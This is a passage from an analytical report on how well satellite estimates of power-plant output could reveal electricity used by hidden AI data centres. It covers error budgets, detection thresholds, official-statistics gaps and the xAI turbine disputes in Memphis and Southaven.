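Climate TRACE also has a general rule for cases where its facility estimates don't add up to an existing national figure. Lancellotti and colleagues describe it as treating the country-level estimate as a lower bound:

published total = the larger of the facility sum and the country-level estimate

If the facilities' emissions add up to more than the country-level estimate, the coalition assumes that the estimate left out some emissions and uses its own sum. If they add up to less, it assumes that it has missed some sources, keeps the country-level figure and spreads the difference across the map according to population, night-time lights or industrial activity.

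This makes sense for an emissions inventory, since missing sources are common, but it makes the total less useful for finding hidden generation. If the plume estimates are too low, as they were for the 50 Indian plants, the facility sum can fall below even an official figure that leaves out some generation. Climate TRACE would then publish the official figure, and its total would appear to confirm that figure independently.

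The rule also biases totals upwards. Suppose the official figure is correct and the facility sum has an unbiased random error of 20 TWh. Taking the larger of the two then overstates the total by 8 TWh on average (0.4 × 20), close to the annual consumption of a 1 GW data centre.

For some types of source, the coalition calculates the national total by adding up its estimates for individual facilities. It may do this for electricity, because every listed plant already has an estimate. Either way, an analyst looking for a hidden load should work from the plant files.

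The confidence ratings in those files, from "very low" to "very high", reflect how good and how detailed the underlying data are. A figure that an operator reported could rate as highly as one from satellite images, so the ratings don't show which estimates are independent.

### A test on 1,791 American plants

*Assessment of the Climate Trace global powerplant CO2 emissions* is the most detailed outside check on Climate TRACE. Kevin Gurney of Northern Arizona University and six colleagues published it in 2024. They compared Climate TRACE with Vulcan-power, their own database of American power plants, which draws on hourly smokestack measurements and monthly fuel records. Gurney owns equity in a company that distributes Vulcan data, but the underlying records are public.

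The two datasets share no plant codes, so the researchers paired plants less than 50 metres apart. This gave 2,109 pairs for 2019, of which they kept the 1,791 with sufficiently similar names. These pairs cover about 80% of both the American plants in Climate TRACE and those plants' emissions.

| 2019 | Plume estimates | National averages |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 65 | 1,726 |
| Climate TRACE total, million tonnes of CO2 | 390 | 900 |
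| Vulcan total, million tonnes of CO2 | 413 | 1,036 |
| Difference in total | −5.8% | −14.0% |
| Mean difference per plant | −1.1% | −50.0% |
| Standard deviation of differences | 46.4% | 117.7% |
| Plants within 20% of Vulcan | 43.1% | 8.7% |

The 65 plants with plume estimates account for 28% of the emissions in the comparison. More than half of the individual estimates are off by over 20%, but the total for these plants is fairly accurate because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. The absolute errors add up to 24% of the plants' emissions, four times the error in the total. For the other plants, the absolute errors add up to 62% of their emissions.

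Both totals were also too low in 2020 and 2021. The plume estimates were low by 4.5% and 6.2%, and the rest were low by about 14% in each year. Errors this similar from year to year are probably not random, so averaging several years would not remove them.

The plume estimates may be less accurate in other countries than this result suggests, because many of the 65 plants were probably used to train the models. The coalition's own accuracy tests avoided this problem, but its published estimates average four versions of the model, and two of the four had trained on any given plant in the training set.

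National average capacity factors are poor estimates for individual plants because few plants run near the average. Climate TRACE used a capacity factor of about 0.33 for American gas plants, but the most common value in Vulcan was 0.02, which applied to almost a third of them. Many of these plants run for only a few hours a year, when demand peaks. The average for oil plants was 0.14, but 72% of them were at about 0.02. Coal plants were closer to their average, although they ranged widely.

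Northern Arizona University's *NAU scientist raises questions about Al Gore-founded global climate pollution database* reports that Climate TRACE underestimates power plant emissions by an average of 50%, but the totals for those plants differ by only 14%. The researchers divided each difference by the mean of the two estimates, so a difference of −50% means that Climate TRACE's estimate is 40% below the other. The average also gives a small backup plant as much weight as a very large one.

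Even the sign of the −50% is doubtful. The paper defines all differences as Climate TRACE minus Vulcan, but for the same plants it gives a positive mean difference per plant in tonnes and a negative total difference, so at least one sign must be wrong. Also, using 0.33 for a gas plant that runs at 0.02 would make the estimate about 16 times too high, a difference of +177% by the paper's formula. If the percentages have the wrong sign too, Climate TRACE overestimated the typical small plant and underestimated the large ones, though the totals would stay the same.

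Capacity factors based on national averages should give roughly the right national total, so they don't obviously explain the 14% shortfall on their own. Errors in emission factors, errors in plant capacities and the unmatched plants could each explain part of it. The shortfall occurred even though the country has excellent statistics, and false national figures would add a further error.

The team has since compared newer versions of the two datasets. Gurney, Aslam and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the accuracy of the Climate Trace global vehicular and power plant*, found that Climate TRACE's power plant estimates had moved closer to Vulcan's in some respects and further away in others. They still advise caution in using these estimates for local policy or climate science.

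### The coalition's own account

Lancellotti and colleagues don't cite the 2024 assessment, but they concede the main point, that estimates from national averages are more uncertain than plume estimates. They call this a current limitation.

Climate TRACE also discloses that it uses reported data. For each type of source, the coalition compares the available datasets and keeps those it judges most accurate, including self-reported ones. It checks them against direct measurements where those exist. Otherwise, it checks individual inputs, compares datasets with each other or asks experts. In a secretive country, there are few direct measurements, and the other datasets may all repeat the government's figures. The coalition could then choose the official number because nothing contradicts it.

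The paper gives an average error of 1.25 million tonnes of CO2 a year across 7,163 power plants. At 0.9 tonnes per MWh, that is about 1.4 TWh, or 0.16 GW of average output. If 7,163 separate plants were each off by 1.25 million tonnes on average, the errors would add up to 9 billion tonnes, which is two thirds of the world's emissions from electricity and far more than the plants in the comparison could have emitted. So the error is probably an RMSE, which gives large errors more weight, or else the 7,163 counts each plant once for every year.

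An error of this size is small for a plant that emits 35 million tonnes a year, the top of the range in the paper, but it is twice the emissions of an average plant without a plume estimate in the American comparison.

The measurements behind the 1.25 million tonnes come from the United States, Europe, Australia and India. The paper lists 85% of power-sector emissions as subject to checks against direct measurements. Electricity generation makes up 85% of the sector, and heat plants are probably the rest, so the paper has apparently counted all electricity generation as checked because the coalition checked some of it. The coalition can't have checked plants responsible for 85% of emissions, because China, where none of the measurements were made, emits far more than the remaining 15%.

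The paper cites a study in which Climate TRACE's estimates were more than three times what several companies had disclosed, as evidence that Climate TRACE's data can expose underreporting. Some of those companies may well have understated their emissions. But an estimate based on a national average can be wrong by that much at a single plant, so an analyst would need to know how Climate TRACE produced each figure before accusing a company of underreporting.

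Climate TRACE also publishes changes that are much smaller than its errors. It reported that global power-sector emissions fell by 0.13% in 2025, or 20.31 million tonnes, mostly because of India and China. That is about what 2.6 GW of coal plants emit, spread over the whole world. Plume estimates are not accurate enough to establish such a small change, so the finding depends heavily on the statistics that fill the gaps.

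### Plants that are not on any list

The procedure depends on knowing where the plants are. Global Energy Monitor compiles its list from public sources, including government data on individual plants, energy plans, permit applications and industry data. Norman (2024), in *Tracking G7 climate progress with data from 116,095 power plants*, introduced a version that combined Global Energy Monitor's separate trackers for coal, oil and gas, nuclear, hydro, wind, solar and other plants. The list could miss a plant that a state built in secret, because the plant would have no public permit and perhaps no press coverage.

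Even the capacity of known plants can be uncertain. For the related dataset, Global Energy Monitor excluded 16 countries and territories, including Nigeria, Lebanon and Cambodia, because its sources disagreed significantly on how much fossil-fuel capacity those places had.

Finding unlisted plants is harder than checking listed ones, because the analyst has to search the whole country. Mommert, Scheibenreif and colleagues tested a similar task in *Power Plant Classification from Remote Imaging with Deep Learning* (2021). They trained a neural network on Sentinel-2 images of 450 European power plants, each covering one square kilometre, and on images of random places nearby. The network classified each image as one of ten types of plant or as background.

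It was right 90% of the time on average, and 97.5% of the time for solar plants. It recognised coal plants by their coal piles, and oil and gas plants by their storage tanks. In a separate test it identified the type of cooling with 87.5% accuracy, but only 70% for mechanical draft towers, which look like other buildings. Its results could help an analyst fill in or correct the cooling types in a plant list.

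The network would probably be less accurate for plants that were not in its training images. Mommert and colleagues had about nine images of each plant and divided them at random between training and testing, so almost every plant in the test also appeared in the training images. All the plants were in Europe, and the researchers warn that the network may have learned regional features of the landscape and plant design.

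False alarms are a bigger problem for a search. The network mistook 22.6% of the background images for power plants. North Korea covers about 120,000 square kilometres, so at that rate a search of the country would produce about 27,000 false alarms. Checking each one for a minute would take one person about 11 working weeks, which is tedious but feasible. For China, the same calculation gives 2.2 million false alarms and 18 years of work for one person, which a government could divide among a large team.

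An analyst could reduce the number by requiring several images of a site to agree, or by searching only near power lines, railways, gas pipelines and large bodies of water, but would then also miss more real plants. Satellite NO2 data can also be used to search without a list, as the detection of the turbines at Southaven showed, but only for plants with high emissions.

A large coal plant would be hard to miss in either kind of search because it needs a coal yard, a chimney, a way to deliver thousands of tonnes of fuel a day and usually cooling towers or a water outlet. Gas turbines beside a data centre are much less distinctive. They can run on gas from a buried pipeline without storage tanks, and from above they may look like the cooling and backup equipment that any large data centre has.

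## How precise a national total can be

When an analyst adds up the estimates for many plants, independent errors partly cancel and shared biases do not. For N plants with independent errors of typical size σ:

error of the total = √(σ² + σ² + … + σ²) = σ × √N

In the tests in *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes*, the typical error was 1.75 TWh a year per plant. If all 1,042 plants the method covered had independent errors of that size, their total would be off by √1,042 × 1.75 = 56 TWh a year, or 6.5 GW of average output. Judging by their CO2 emissions, those plants generate very roughly 4,800 TWh a year. The error would therefore be about 1.2% of the total, compared with 38% of output for an average plant.

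If instead every estimate is too low by a fraction b:

error of the total = b × total generation

A 5% bias in a total of 6,000 TWh, slightly more than China's coal plants generate in a year, produces an error of 300 TWh, or an average of 34 GW over the year. The error is the same whether 100 or 1,000 plants generate that total.

Most real errors are partly shared. If the errors at any two plants have a correlation of ρ:

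error of the total = σ × √N × √(1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is only 0.01, the error of the total rises from 56 TWh to 191 TWh, or 22 GW. A correlation that weak would be impossible to notice by comparing a few plants.

Of these numbers, only the 1.75 TWh is measured. The 5% bias and the 0.01 correlation are illustrative.

### Sums that researchers can check

Nobody seems to have published a test of a satellite-only estimate of a whole country's electricity generation. The closest substitutes are total estimates for groups of plants whose output is known. For each region in the plume tests, the next table compares the error that the group's total would typically have if plant errors were independent (√N × RMSE) with the error it actually had (N × average bias).

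| Plants tested | Number | Expected error if independent, TWh a year | Actual error, TWh a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, training | 78 | 15 | +5 |
| US, outside | 6 | 7 | −4 |
| Europe, training | 59 | 11 | +21 |
| Europe, outside | 27 | 7 | −15 |
| Australia, training | 7 | 5 | −10 |
| India, outside | 50 | 15 | −69 |
| Türkiye, outside | 8 | 6 | −8 |

The actual errors are typically about twice the expected ones. India's error is 4.6 times the expected one, which chance can't plausibly explain. An analyst who assumed independence would have expected the Indian total to be within about 30 TWh of the truth, but it was off by more than twice that.

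In the American comparison in *Assessment of the Climate Trace global powerplant CO2 emissions*, estimated 2019 emissions from the 65 plants with plume estimates were 5.8% too low in total. The estimates for individual plants were off by an average of 0.42 million tonnes of carbon in either direction. If those errors were independent and roughly normal, the total would typically be off by 3.8%, so chance could account for most of the 5.8%. The same calculation for the 1,726 plants with national average capacity factors gives about 2%, but their total was off by 14%. A few very large errors could raise the 2% somewhat, but most of the 14% must come from a bias the estimates share.

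TransitionZero's average error of 11% for Chinese provinces is weaker evidence, because it comes from a comparison with Chinese government data.

For nitrogen dioxide, Kuhlmann and colleagues found that estimates averaged 9% above reported emissions, with a spread of 20% between plants. With 18 plants, the average is uncertain by 20% ÷ √18, or about 5%. The shared bias in Europe and the United States could therefore be from nearly zero to 18%. It could be larger where the air chemistry is different.

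### What more images would fix

More images reduce random errors, but they do little for most of the biases that could affect a national total.

| Source of shared bias | Methods affected | Would more images help? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of the overpass | Plumes, NO2, CO2 | Only at other hours | Night-time thermal or radar images |
| Hot, dry climate | Plumes | No | Thermal images, tests in similar climates |
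| Pull towards average output | Plumes | Slightly | Training on plants that run hard |
| Emission factors | NO2, CO2 | No | Data on fuel, burners and catalysts |
| Plume chemistry | NO2 | No | Local simulations |
| Plant efficiency | Waste heat, CO2 | No | Design data for each plant |
| Unobserved plants | All | No | Better plant lists and other sensors |

Kuhlmann and colleagues build this distinction into their uncertainties. They allow an error of 30% per overpass because a plant's output varies, which shrinks as overpasses accumulate, and another 10% that never shrinks. Leaving out measurement noise, the error after n overpasses is:

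error = √(30%² ÷ n + 10%²)

The formula gives an error of 11.1% for the plant with the fewest usable overpasses (38) and 10.3% for the one with the most (170), so more than four times as many images reduce the error by less than one percentage point. The 10% error is an assumption about a single plant. If plants shared that error fully, all of it would carry over to the national total.

The way analysts average the images can also bias a national total. Kuhlmann and colleagues use the median of a plant's twelve monthly values as its annual figure, to limit the effect of outliers. This is sensible for comparing plants, but the sum of the medians can differ from the true total. A plant that runs at 1,000 MW for five months and stands idle for seven has a median output of zero but an average of about 420 MW. A national total therefore requires averages and another way to deal with outliers.

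Errors in plant lists can bias a total in either direction. Kuhlmann and colleagues found that one global inventory assigned 4,000 tonnes of nitrogen oxide emissions for 2021 to the Gorgas power plant in Alabama, which closed in 2019. The error probably came from a plant database dating from 2009. If closed plants are removed late and new plants are added late, the two errors might happen to cancel and leave the total roughly right, until a country builds or closes plants faster than usual.

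### An error budget for China

Each source's share of a country's electricity shows where the error in the national total would come from. *Global Electricity Review 2026* (Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues, 2026) puts China's electricity demand in 2025 at 10,573 TWh and its coal generation at 5,757 TWh. The other generation figures below are derived from the growth rates and shares in the same review. The errors are illustrative, and only those for coal and wind are based on measurement.

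| Source | Generation, TWh | Error assumed | Error, TWh | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 5,757 | 5% | 288 | Close to the 5.8% for 65 American plants |
| Hydro | about 1,400 | 10% | 140 | Assumed |
| Solar | 1,175 | 10% | 118 | Assumed |
| Wind | 1,135 | 14% | 159 | Median bias of one weather dataset in tests |
| Nuclear | about 490 | 2% | 10 | Assumed |
| Gas | about 340 | 20% | 68 | Assumed |
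| Other | about 280 | 20% | 56 | Assumed |

If the errors for different sources are independent, they combine to 387 TWh, or 3.7% of the total. That is equivalent to 44 GW running all year. The coal error is probably underestimated, because the 65 American plants all had visible plumes and many Chinese plants don't.

Better monitoring of coal plants would improve the national total less than their share of generation suggests. Even with a perfect figure for coal, the combined error would still be 258 TWh, or 2.4%, mostly from wind, hydro and solar power.

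Even with no shared bias, independent errors at 1,000 Chinese coal plants would add up to about 55 TWh over a year, or an average of 6.3 GW.

### How large a discrepancy has to be

If a country's official total is accurate, the satellite total minus the official total varies around zero with a standard error s. If that error is normally distributed, it exceeds 1.645 × s only 5% of the time, so an analyst who accepts a 5% rate of false alarms should ignore a satellite total that exceeds the official one by less than that.

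Now suppose the state hides a load L and leaves the matching generation out of its figures. The excess is then L on average. For it to pass 1.645 × s in 90% of cases, L has to be a further 1.282 × s above that limit:

L = (1.645 + 1.282) × s ≈ 2.9 × s

A load of 1.645 × s would raise the alarm only half the time.

The standard error s also has to account for shared biases. An analyst would correct for a bias of known size and direction, so s includes the uncertainty that remains after correction.

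A 1 GW load uses 8.76 TWh a year. It is detectable only if the error in the national total, s, is at most 3.0 TWh. If that error is 5% of the total, the load is detectable only in a country that generates up to about 60 TWh a year. If the error is 1%, the limit rises to about 300 TWh.

| Country | Annual total, TWh | 1 GW as a share of the total | Detectable load at 5% error | Detectable load at 1% error | Error needed to detect 1 GW |
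|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10,573 | 0.08% | 177 GW | 35 GW | 0.03% |
| A country the size of the UK | 322 | 2.7% | 5.4 GW | 1.1 GW | 0.9% |
| North Korea | about 25 | 35% | 0.4 GW | 0.1 GW | 12% |

The first two totals are Fulghum and colleagues' figures for electricity demand in 2025. The UK imports some of its electricity, so the second row represents a hypothetical country that generates as much as the UK uses. The North Korean total is a round number close to recent South Korean estimates. The 5% and 1% errors are illustrative, and no published test has achieved an error near 1%.

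A single 1 GW load is impossible to detect in China's national total, because demand there grew by 503 TWh in 2025, equivalent to adding a 1 GW load every six days.

North Korea has no official total to check an estimate against, although even a 12% error would be small enough there. Ember's *Data Methodology* takes North Korean generation since 2003 from a South Korean government database, so an excess over that figure might only mean that the South Korean estimate was wrong. Much of the country's electricity also comes from hydropower, which is hard to estimate from orbit. Still, a new gigawatt would require the country to raise its generation by about a third, and an analyst might notice that increase at individual plants without a precise national total.

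A 5% rate of false alarms is also high if hidden loads are rare. Suppose analysts make 100 comparisons, each for one country in one year, and two of them involve a hidden load just large enough to meet the threshold. They can expect about 1.8 correct alarms and 4.9 false ones, so nearly three quarters of the alarms would be wrong. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% raises the threshold from 2.9 to 4.4 standard errors. At a 5% national error, a hidden load of 1 GW would then be detectable only in a country that generates no more than about 40 TWh a year.

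### Gaps in the official figures

The threshold also depends on errors in the official total:

s = √(satellite error² + official error²)

In the UK-sized country, an honest error of 1% in the official total is 3.2 TWh. That alone exceeds the 3.0 TWh allowed, so even a perfect satellite estimate would not reliably reveal 1 GW.

Differences in what the figures cover can be much larger. China's National Bureau of Statistics counted 9,715.9 TWh of generation in 2025, according to Sxcoal's *China Dec power generation edges up 0.1% YoY, NBS* (2026). The National Energy Administration counted 10,368.2 TWh of consumption, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). The highest of the three figures, 10,573 TWh from Fulghum and colleagues at Ember, exceeds the lowest by 857 TWh, equivalent to 98 GW running all year.

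Differences in coverage can explain the gap between a satellite total and China's official figure without any deception. According to its notes, the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Energy Production in December 2025* covers only the output of industrial firms above a certain size. Ember gives the cut-off as annual revenue of 20 million yuan, and adds that the bureau's monthly figures leave out distributed solar. Even with a perfect satellite total, an analyst who overlooked these exclusions could wrongly conclude that China was hiding dozens of gigawatts.

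Some statistics give gross generation, and others subtract the electricity that plants use to run their own pumps, fans and scrubbers. Ember assumes a difference of 6% for plants that burn fuel. For China's coal plants, that comes to 345 TWh a year, or an average of 39 GW. The satellite plume models were trained on European data, which are net, and American data, which are gross. Their estimates therefore fall somewhere in between, and nobody has published a correction.

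Many factories have their own power plants. Ember warns that monthly statistics, especially those from grid operators, may leave these plants out. *Carbon Monitor-Power* (2022), a dataset of hourly and daily generation, relies mainly on data from national grids and doesn't count off-grid power. Satellites record factory plants like any others, so including them would raise a satellite estimate above the grid total even if nothing was misreported.

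The figures for the latest year are often partly estimates. Fulghum and colleagues had 2025 data for 91 countries, which account for 93% of world demand. To produce regional and world totals, Ember fills in the missing countries from past trends. For a secretive country, an analyst may therefore compare a satellite estimate with a projection without realizing it.

Even well-regarded compilers disagree about how much the world's electricity generation grew in 2025. Fulghum and colleagues at Ember report 849 TWh, and the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) gives a little over 850 TWh. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* gives about 940 TWh, using Energy Institute data. The gap of about 90 TWh is equivalent to 10 GW running all year, and it exists even though Ember takes much of its historical data from the Energy Institute.

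### Combining methods

An analyst can reduce the error by combining estimates from different methods, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. For two independent estimates x₁ and x₂ with errors σ₁ and σ₂, the best average weights each by the inverse of its squared error:

combined estimate = (x₁ ÷ σ₁² + x₂ ÷ σ₂²) ÷ (1 ÷ σ₁² + 1 ÷ σ₂²)

combined error = 1 ÷ √(1 ÷ σ₁² + 1 ÷ σ₂²)

If vapour plumes give a coal total with an error of 5% and NO2 gives one with an error of 10%, the plume estimate gets four times the weight and the combined error is 4.5%. Adding a CO2 estimate with an error of 10% reduces it to 4.1%. Getting from 5% to 1% this way would take 25 independent methods, each with an error of 5%.

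The formula for independent errors fails when methods share inputs. Suppose two methods each have an error of 5%, made up of a 4% error that they share and a 3% error of their own (4² + 3² = 5²). Averaging them reduces only the 3% error, so the result has an error of 4.5%, while the formula gives 3.5%. Adding more methods with the same shared error would not bring the total below 4%.

Some shared inputs are easy to overlook. Kuhlmann and colleagues take their wind speeds from ERA5, the same reconstruction of past weather that Gruber and colleagues used to estimate the output of wind farms. If ERA5 winds were 5% too low in some country, NO2 estimates for its coal plants would be about 5% too low and estimates for its wind farms about 14% too low. These errors would add up in the national total, whereas in the budget for China they are assumed to partly cancel. The plume, NO2 and CO2 methods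 also all depend on daylight, so combining them does not show what plants do at night.

Weighting estimates by their stated errors makes the average too low when each error is a percentage of the estimate itself. Suppose a plant emits 100 units and two passes give 80 and 120, each with a stated error of 20%. The errors are 16 and 24 units, so the lower estimate gets 2.25 times the weight and the weighted average is 92. Kuhlmann and colleagues avoid this bias by using a plain average. Someone combining whole methods could instead calculate each error as a percentage of a common provisional value.

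Shared inputs can also make two datasets agree. Climate TRACE reported a 0.13% fall in power-sector emissions for 2025, close to the 0.04% fall that Fulghum and colleagues report. But Climate TRACE relies partly on Ember's statistics, and its 2026 mid-year review also takes total generation from Ember.

### Changes from year to year

A constant bias matters much less for year-to-year comparisons. In the UK-sized country, a constant bias of −5% makes the estimated annual total 16 TWh too low. But if a new 1 GW load adds 8.76 TWh a year, the satellite estimate still rises by 8.3 TWh.

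More generally, if the errors in two years have the same size s and a correlation of r:

error of the change = s × √(2 × (1 − r))

With s at 5% and r at 0.95, the change is accurate to 1.6% of total generation. With r at 0.99, it is accurate to 0.7%, which would be enough to detect 1 GW in the UK-sized country, if the official change were exact. If r is below 0.5, the change is less accurate than the level.

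The American comparison is a small measured test covering three years, including the sharp fall in generation in 2020 and the recovery in 2021.

| Plants | Period | Change in Climate TRACE | Change in Vulcan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plume estimates | 2019 to 2020 | −16.2% | −17.2% |
| Plume estimates | 2020 to 2021 | +10.0% | +11.9% |
| National averages | 2019 to 2020 | −6.8% | −6.7% |
| National averages | 2020 to 2021 | +3.0% | +2.8% |

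For the plants with plume estimates, the changes are off by one to two percentage points, compared with 4.5 to 6.2% for the levels. Each change is off by about 2.2 million tonnes of carbon, which at 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per MWh is 9 TWh, or 1 GW running all year. The detection threshold for this group of about 60 plants would therefore be around 3 GW. If the errors were independent from plant to plant, the threshold for a fleet of 1,000 plants would be around 12 GW. These figures are rough because they rest on two changes, and the number of matched plants fell from 65 to 60 over the period.

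Estimates for the other plants appear even more accurate for changes, to about 0.2 percentage points, although the estimated levels are 14% too low. That accuracy comes from the national statistics on which their capacity factors are based, so it would not help an analyst find unreported generation.

Comparing changes works only while the bias is stable, and several things can shift it:

- **The grid.** China's solar generation rose by 40% in 2025, and Fulghum and colleagues describe coal plants there as moving from steady to more flexible operation, which changes the time-of-day bias. A drift of half a percentage point in the estimate for coal would be 29 TWh, or 3.3 GW.
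- **The weather.** Vapour plumes shrink in a hot, dry year.
- **The equipment.** New catalysts cut nitrogen oxides without any change in generation.
- **The dataset.** One Climate TRACE release added 1,888 biomass plants at once. An analyst who compared that release with an older one would see a jump that never happened.

Revisions can reverse a bias. The preprint of *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* underestimated CO2 emissions from 24 Indian plants on average, while the published version slightly overestimated them, although the overall error in generation was still 1.75 TWh. The analyst therefore has to recalculate the estimates for every year with the same version of the models, plant list and emission factors.

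Official growth rates need the same care. In 2025, China's reported generation by larger firms grew 2.2%, while its reported total electricity consumption grew 5%. The difference is roughly 280 TWh, or an average of 32 GW. Rooftop solar probably accounts for a good part of it, since it adds to the consumption figures but not to the output of larger firms.

Comparing changes also can't reveal a load that was already running in the first year. A hidden data centre that grows by 100 MW a year adds less than 0.9 TWh to each annual change. To detect that growth, the analyst would have to compare years far enough apart for it to accumulate, which gives the bias more time to drift.

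## Which hidden loads would show

Satellites can measure what power plants produce, but a hidden data centre is a consumer. Over a year, a country's electricity balances:

generation + imports = consumption + exports + losses

The methods described so far estimate only generation. If a state reports its generation truthfully and hides a load elsewhere in the electricity balance, such as under losses (the electricity that wires and transformers turn into heat on the way to customers), a perfect satellite estimate will match the official figure and so won't reveal the load.

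### Four cases

Suppose a country generates 300 TWh a year, and a concealed data centre then starts drawing 1 GW continuously, or 8.76 TWh a year. The table excludes losses and assumes an exact satellite estimate.

| Case | Actual generation, TWh | Official generation, TWh | Satellite excess, TWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation reported truthfully, load labelled as something else | 308.8 | 308.8 | 0 |
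| Generation under-reported | 308.8 | 300 | 8.8 |
| Other consumers cut back to make room | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Dedicated plant off the public grid, outside the official total | 308.8 | 300 | 8.8 |

When a state labels the load as something else, the false figure is in its consumption statistics, so the two totals still agree. That agreement is evidence that the generation figures are accurate, but it doesn't show who used the electricity. To find out, the analyst has to examine the supposed user. For example, smelting a tonne of aluminium takes roughly 14 MWh, so a smelter that really used another 8.76 TWh should have made about 600,000 tonnes more metal.

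A national satellite total is suited to the case where a country under-reports its generation, because the satellite total then exceeds the reported total by the size of the hidden load. Even then, the analyst can detect the load reliably only if the error in the satellite total is no more than about 3 TWh, or 1% of this country's generation.

If other consumers cut back by 8.76 TWh to offset the hidden load, the power plants run exactly as before, so the load affects neither the annual total nor the change from the previous year. Any evidence would be in consumption, such as dimmer cities at night or idle factories. A cut of 3% could easily be mistaken for the effect of a weak economy, but in North Korea the same load would take about a third of all electricity.

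A dedicated plant off the public grid makes the satellite estimate exceed the official total only if the analyst's plant list includes it and the official total does not. This excess isn't proof of lying, since official totals often leave out private plants. Finding the plant itself is more useful than finding a national excess, because whatever uses its electricity is probably nearby. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be possible to generate substantial power covertly, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity.

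### One plant or many

Hidden output is much easier to detect at a single plant than in a national total if the state has declared that plant's output. For a 2 GW plant, a typical error of 0.15 in the capacity factor is 0.3 GW. If the state declares the plant idle but it is producing 1 GW, its true capacity factor is 0.5, which is 3.3 typical errors above the declared value. If errors are normally distributed, an estimate would exceed an accurate declaration by that much less than once in 2,000 checks.

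When N similar plants share a load L equally, and each has capacity C and an independent capacity factor error e:

signal ÷ error = L ÷ (e × C × √N)

This ratio is 3.3 for the 2 GW plant. For 200 plants of 1 GW each, it is 0.47, because the extra output is 5 MW per plant, or 1 GW in total, while the error in the total is 2.1 GW. A bias of 0.01 in capacity factor shared by all the plants would add another 2 GW of error. A gigawatt spread over hundreds of plants would therefore not stand out at any one plant or in their total.

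The vapour plume models would understate the difference at the 2 GW plant because they pull estimates towards the average. Based on the 30-day results for cooling towers, the expected estimate is 0.13 of capacity for an idle plant and 0.48 for one running at half capacity. This reduces the difference from 1 GW to 0.7 GW, which is still more than twice the typical error. It also helps that the models are better at detecting whether a plant is running than at estimating its output.

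One image of a plume is not enough to accuse anyone of false reporting, because some plants had a visible plume while reporting zero generation even in countries with no obvious reason to lie. Repeated plumes over a supposedly closed plant would be much harder to explain.

Many secretive states publish no figures for individual plants, so the analyst has no declared output to check. On a shared grid, proving that a plant ran would also not show where its electricity went.

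### The turbines in Memphis

A dispute in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how this kind of check works when the plant is easy to see. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI turned an empty factory there into Colossus, a data centre for training AI models. Chow (2025) reports in *We Are the Last of the Forgotten* that in August 2024 the local utility could offer 50 MW, a third of what xAI wanted. The company brought in 35 gas turbines with a combined capacity of 421 MW.

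The turbines had no air permits. According to The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines*, regulators initially held that temporary turbines didn't need them. Willison (2025) quotes the argument, made in a webinar, that temporary sources can stay for up to 364 days without a permit.

In January 2025 xAI applied for permits for 15 turbines that it said would be permanent. In April the mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, said the turbines were only a backup source and that just 15 were in use. That month the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which represents the civil rights organisation NAACP in the dispute, commissioned a flight over the site with a thermal camera. DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* reports that 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off heat.

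At the average size of 12 MW, 15 turbines could produce 180 MW and 33 could produce about 400 MW. The images are strong evidence against the mayor's figure, because it is unlikely that all 18 extra turbines were off but still warm from recent use. They are weaker evidence of how much power the turbines were producing, because a turbine at half power is also hot. By the summer, Colossus had about 230,000 chips. At 1.3 kilowatts each, they would draw about 300 MW, some of it from the grid, so the turbines were probably not all running at full power.

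The thermal images came from an aircraft, and a secretive state would probably not allow such a flight. Landsat's thermal images are too coarse to separate neighbouring turbines, but sharper commercial images might be good enough.

Joshua Fu and Zhixu Sun of the University of Tennessee also looked for the turbines' emissions in satellite measurements of NO2, at the request of TIME, which published Chow's article. They compared NO2 levels before and after June 2024. The average level rose by 3%. Peak levels rose by 79% in the area immediately around the data centre and by 9% in Boxtown, a neighbourhood a few miles away.

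One would expect a small change in the average. According to manufacturers' data, the turbines could emit 1,200 to 2,000 US tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or about 120 to 210 kg an hour. The Miami Fort coal plant emitted more, at 260 kg an hour, and its plume was still too faint to see. Peak levels depend on a few extreme readings, which calm weather can raise. Fu and Sun attributed the changes to both the turbines and heavier use of the nearby Allen gas plant, so the data could not show how many turbines were running.

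*Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, by Batbaatar and colleagues at the University of Memphis, found no significant change in satellite measurements of fine particles after 1 September 2024. Their computer model predicted an increase of about 1%. This doesn't contradict the NO2 result, because the satellites were measuring a different pollutant. It also doesn't help establish how many turbines were running, because the model used emissions figures supplied by the company, and a 1% increase in particles would be hard to detect from orbit whether there were 15 turbines running or 33.

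According to Chow, xAI and its supporters replied that the turbines were legal, temporary and barely polluting. Brent Mayo, the company's local representative, told a permit hearing that planned upgrades would make xAI "the lowest-emitting facility in the country". Patrick Anderson, an SELC attorney quoted in Floodlight's *A different set of rules*, had hoped the thermal images would persuade the county health department to step in, but "that never happened". Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* reports that the department approved the permit for 15 turbines after SELC threatened to sue, and that the temporary turbines disappeared from Memphis around the time similar ones began appearing in Mississippi.

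Those machines were the Southaven turbines that power the larger Colossus 2 data centre. The company said in January 2026 that it was running 27 turbines. State regulators counted 46 at the site in May, 60 in June and 69 in July. The regulators had allowed each turbine to run for up to 12 months without a permit. On 30 July, just before the first units reached that limit, a state commission agreed to let 13 of them run until the end of the year.

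The NAACP sued in April, arguing that dozens of portable turbines working together are one power plant and need a permit. The US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case and said that shutting off the power would threaten AI innovation and national security. The court refused, according to Stan (2026) in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*, adds that the judge confirmed the NAACP's standing to sue.

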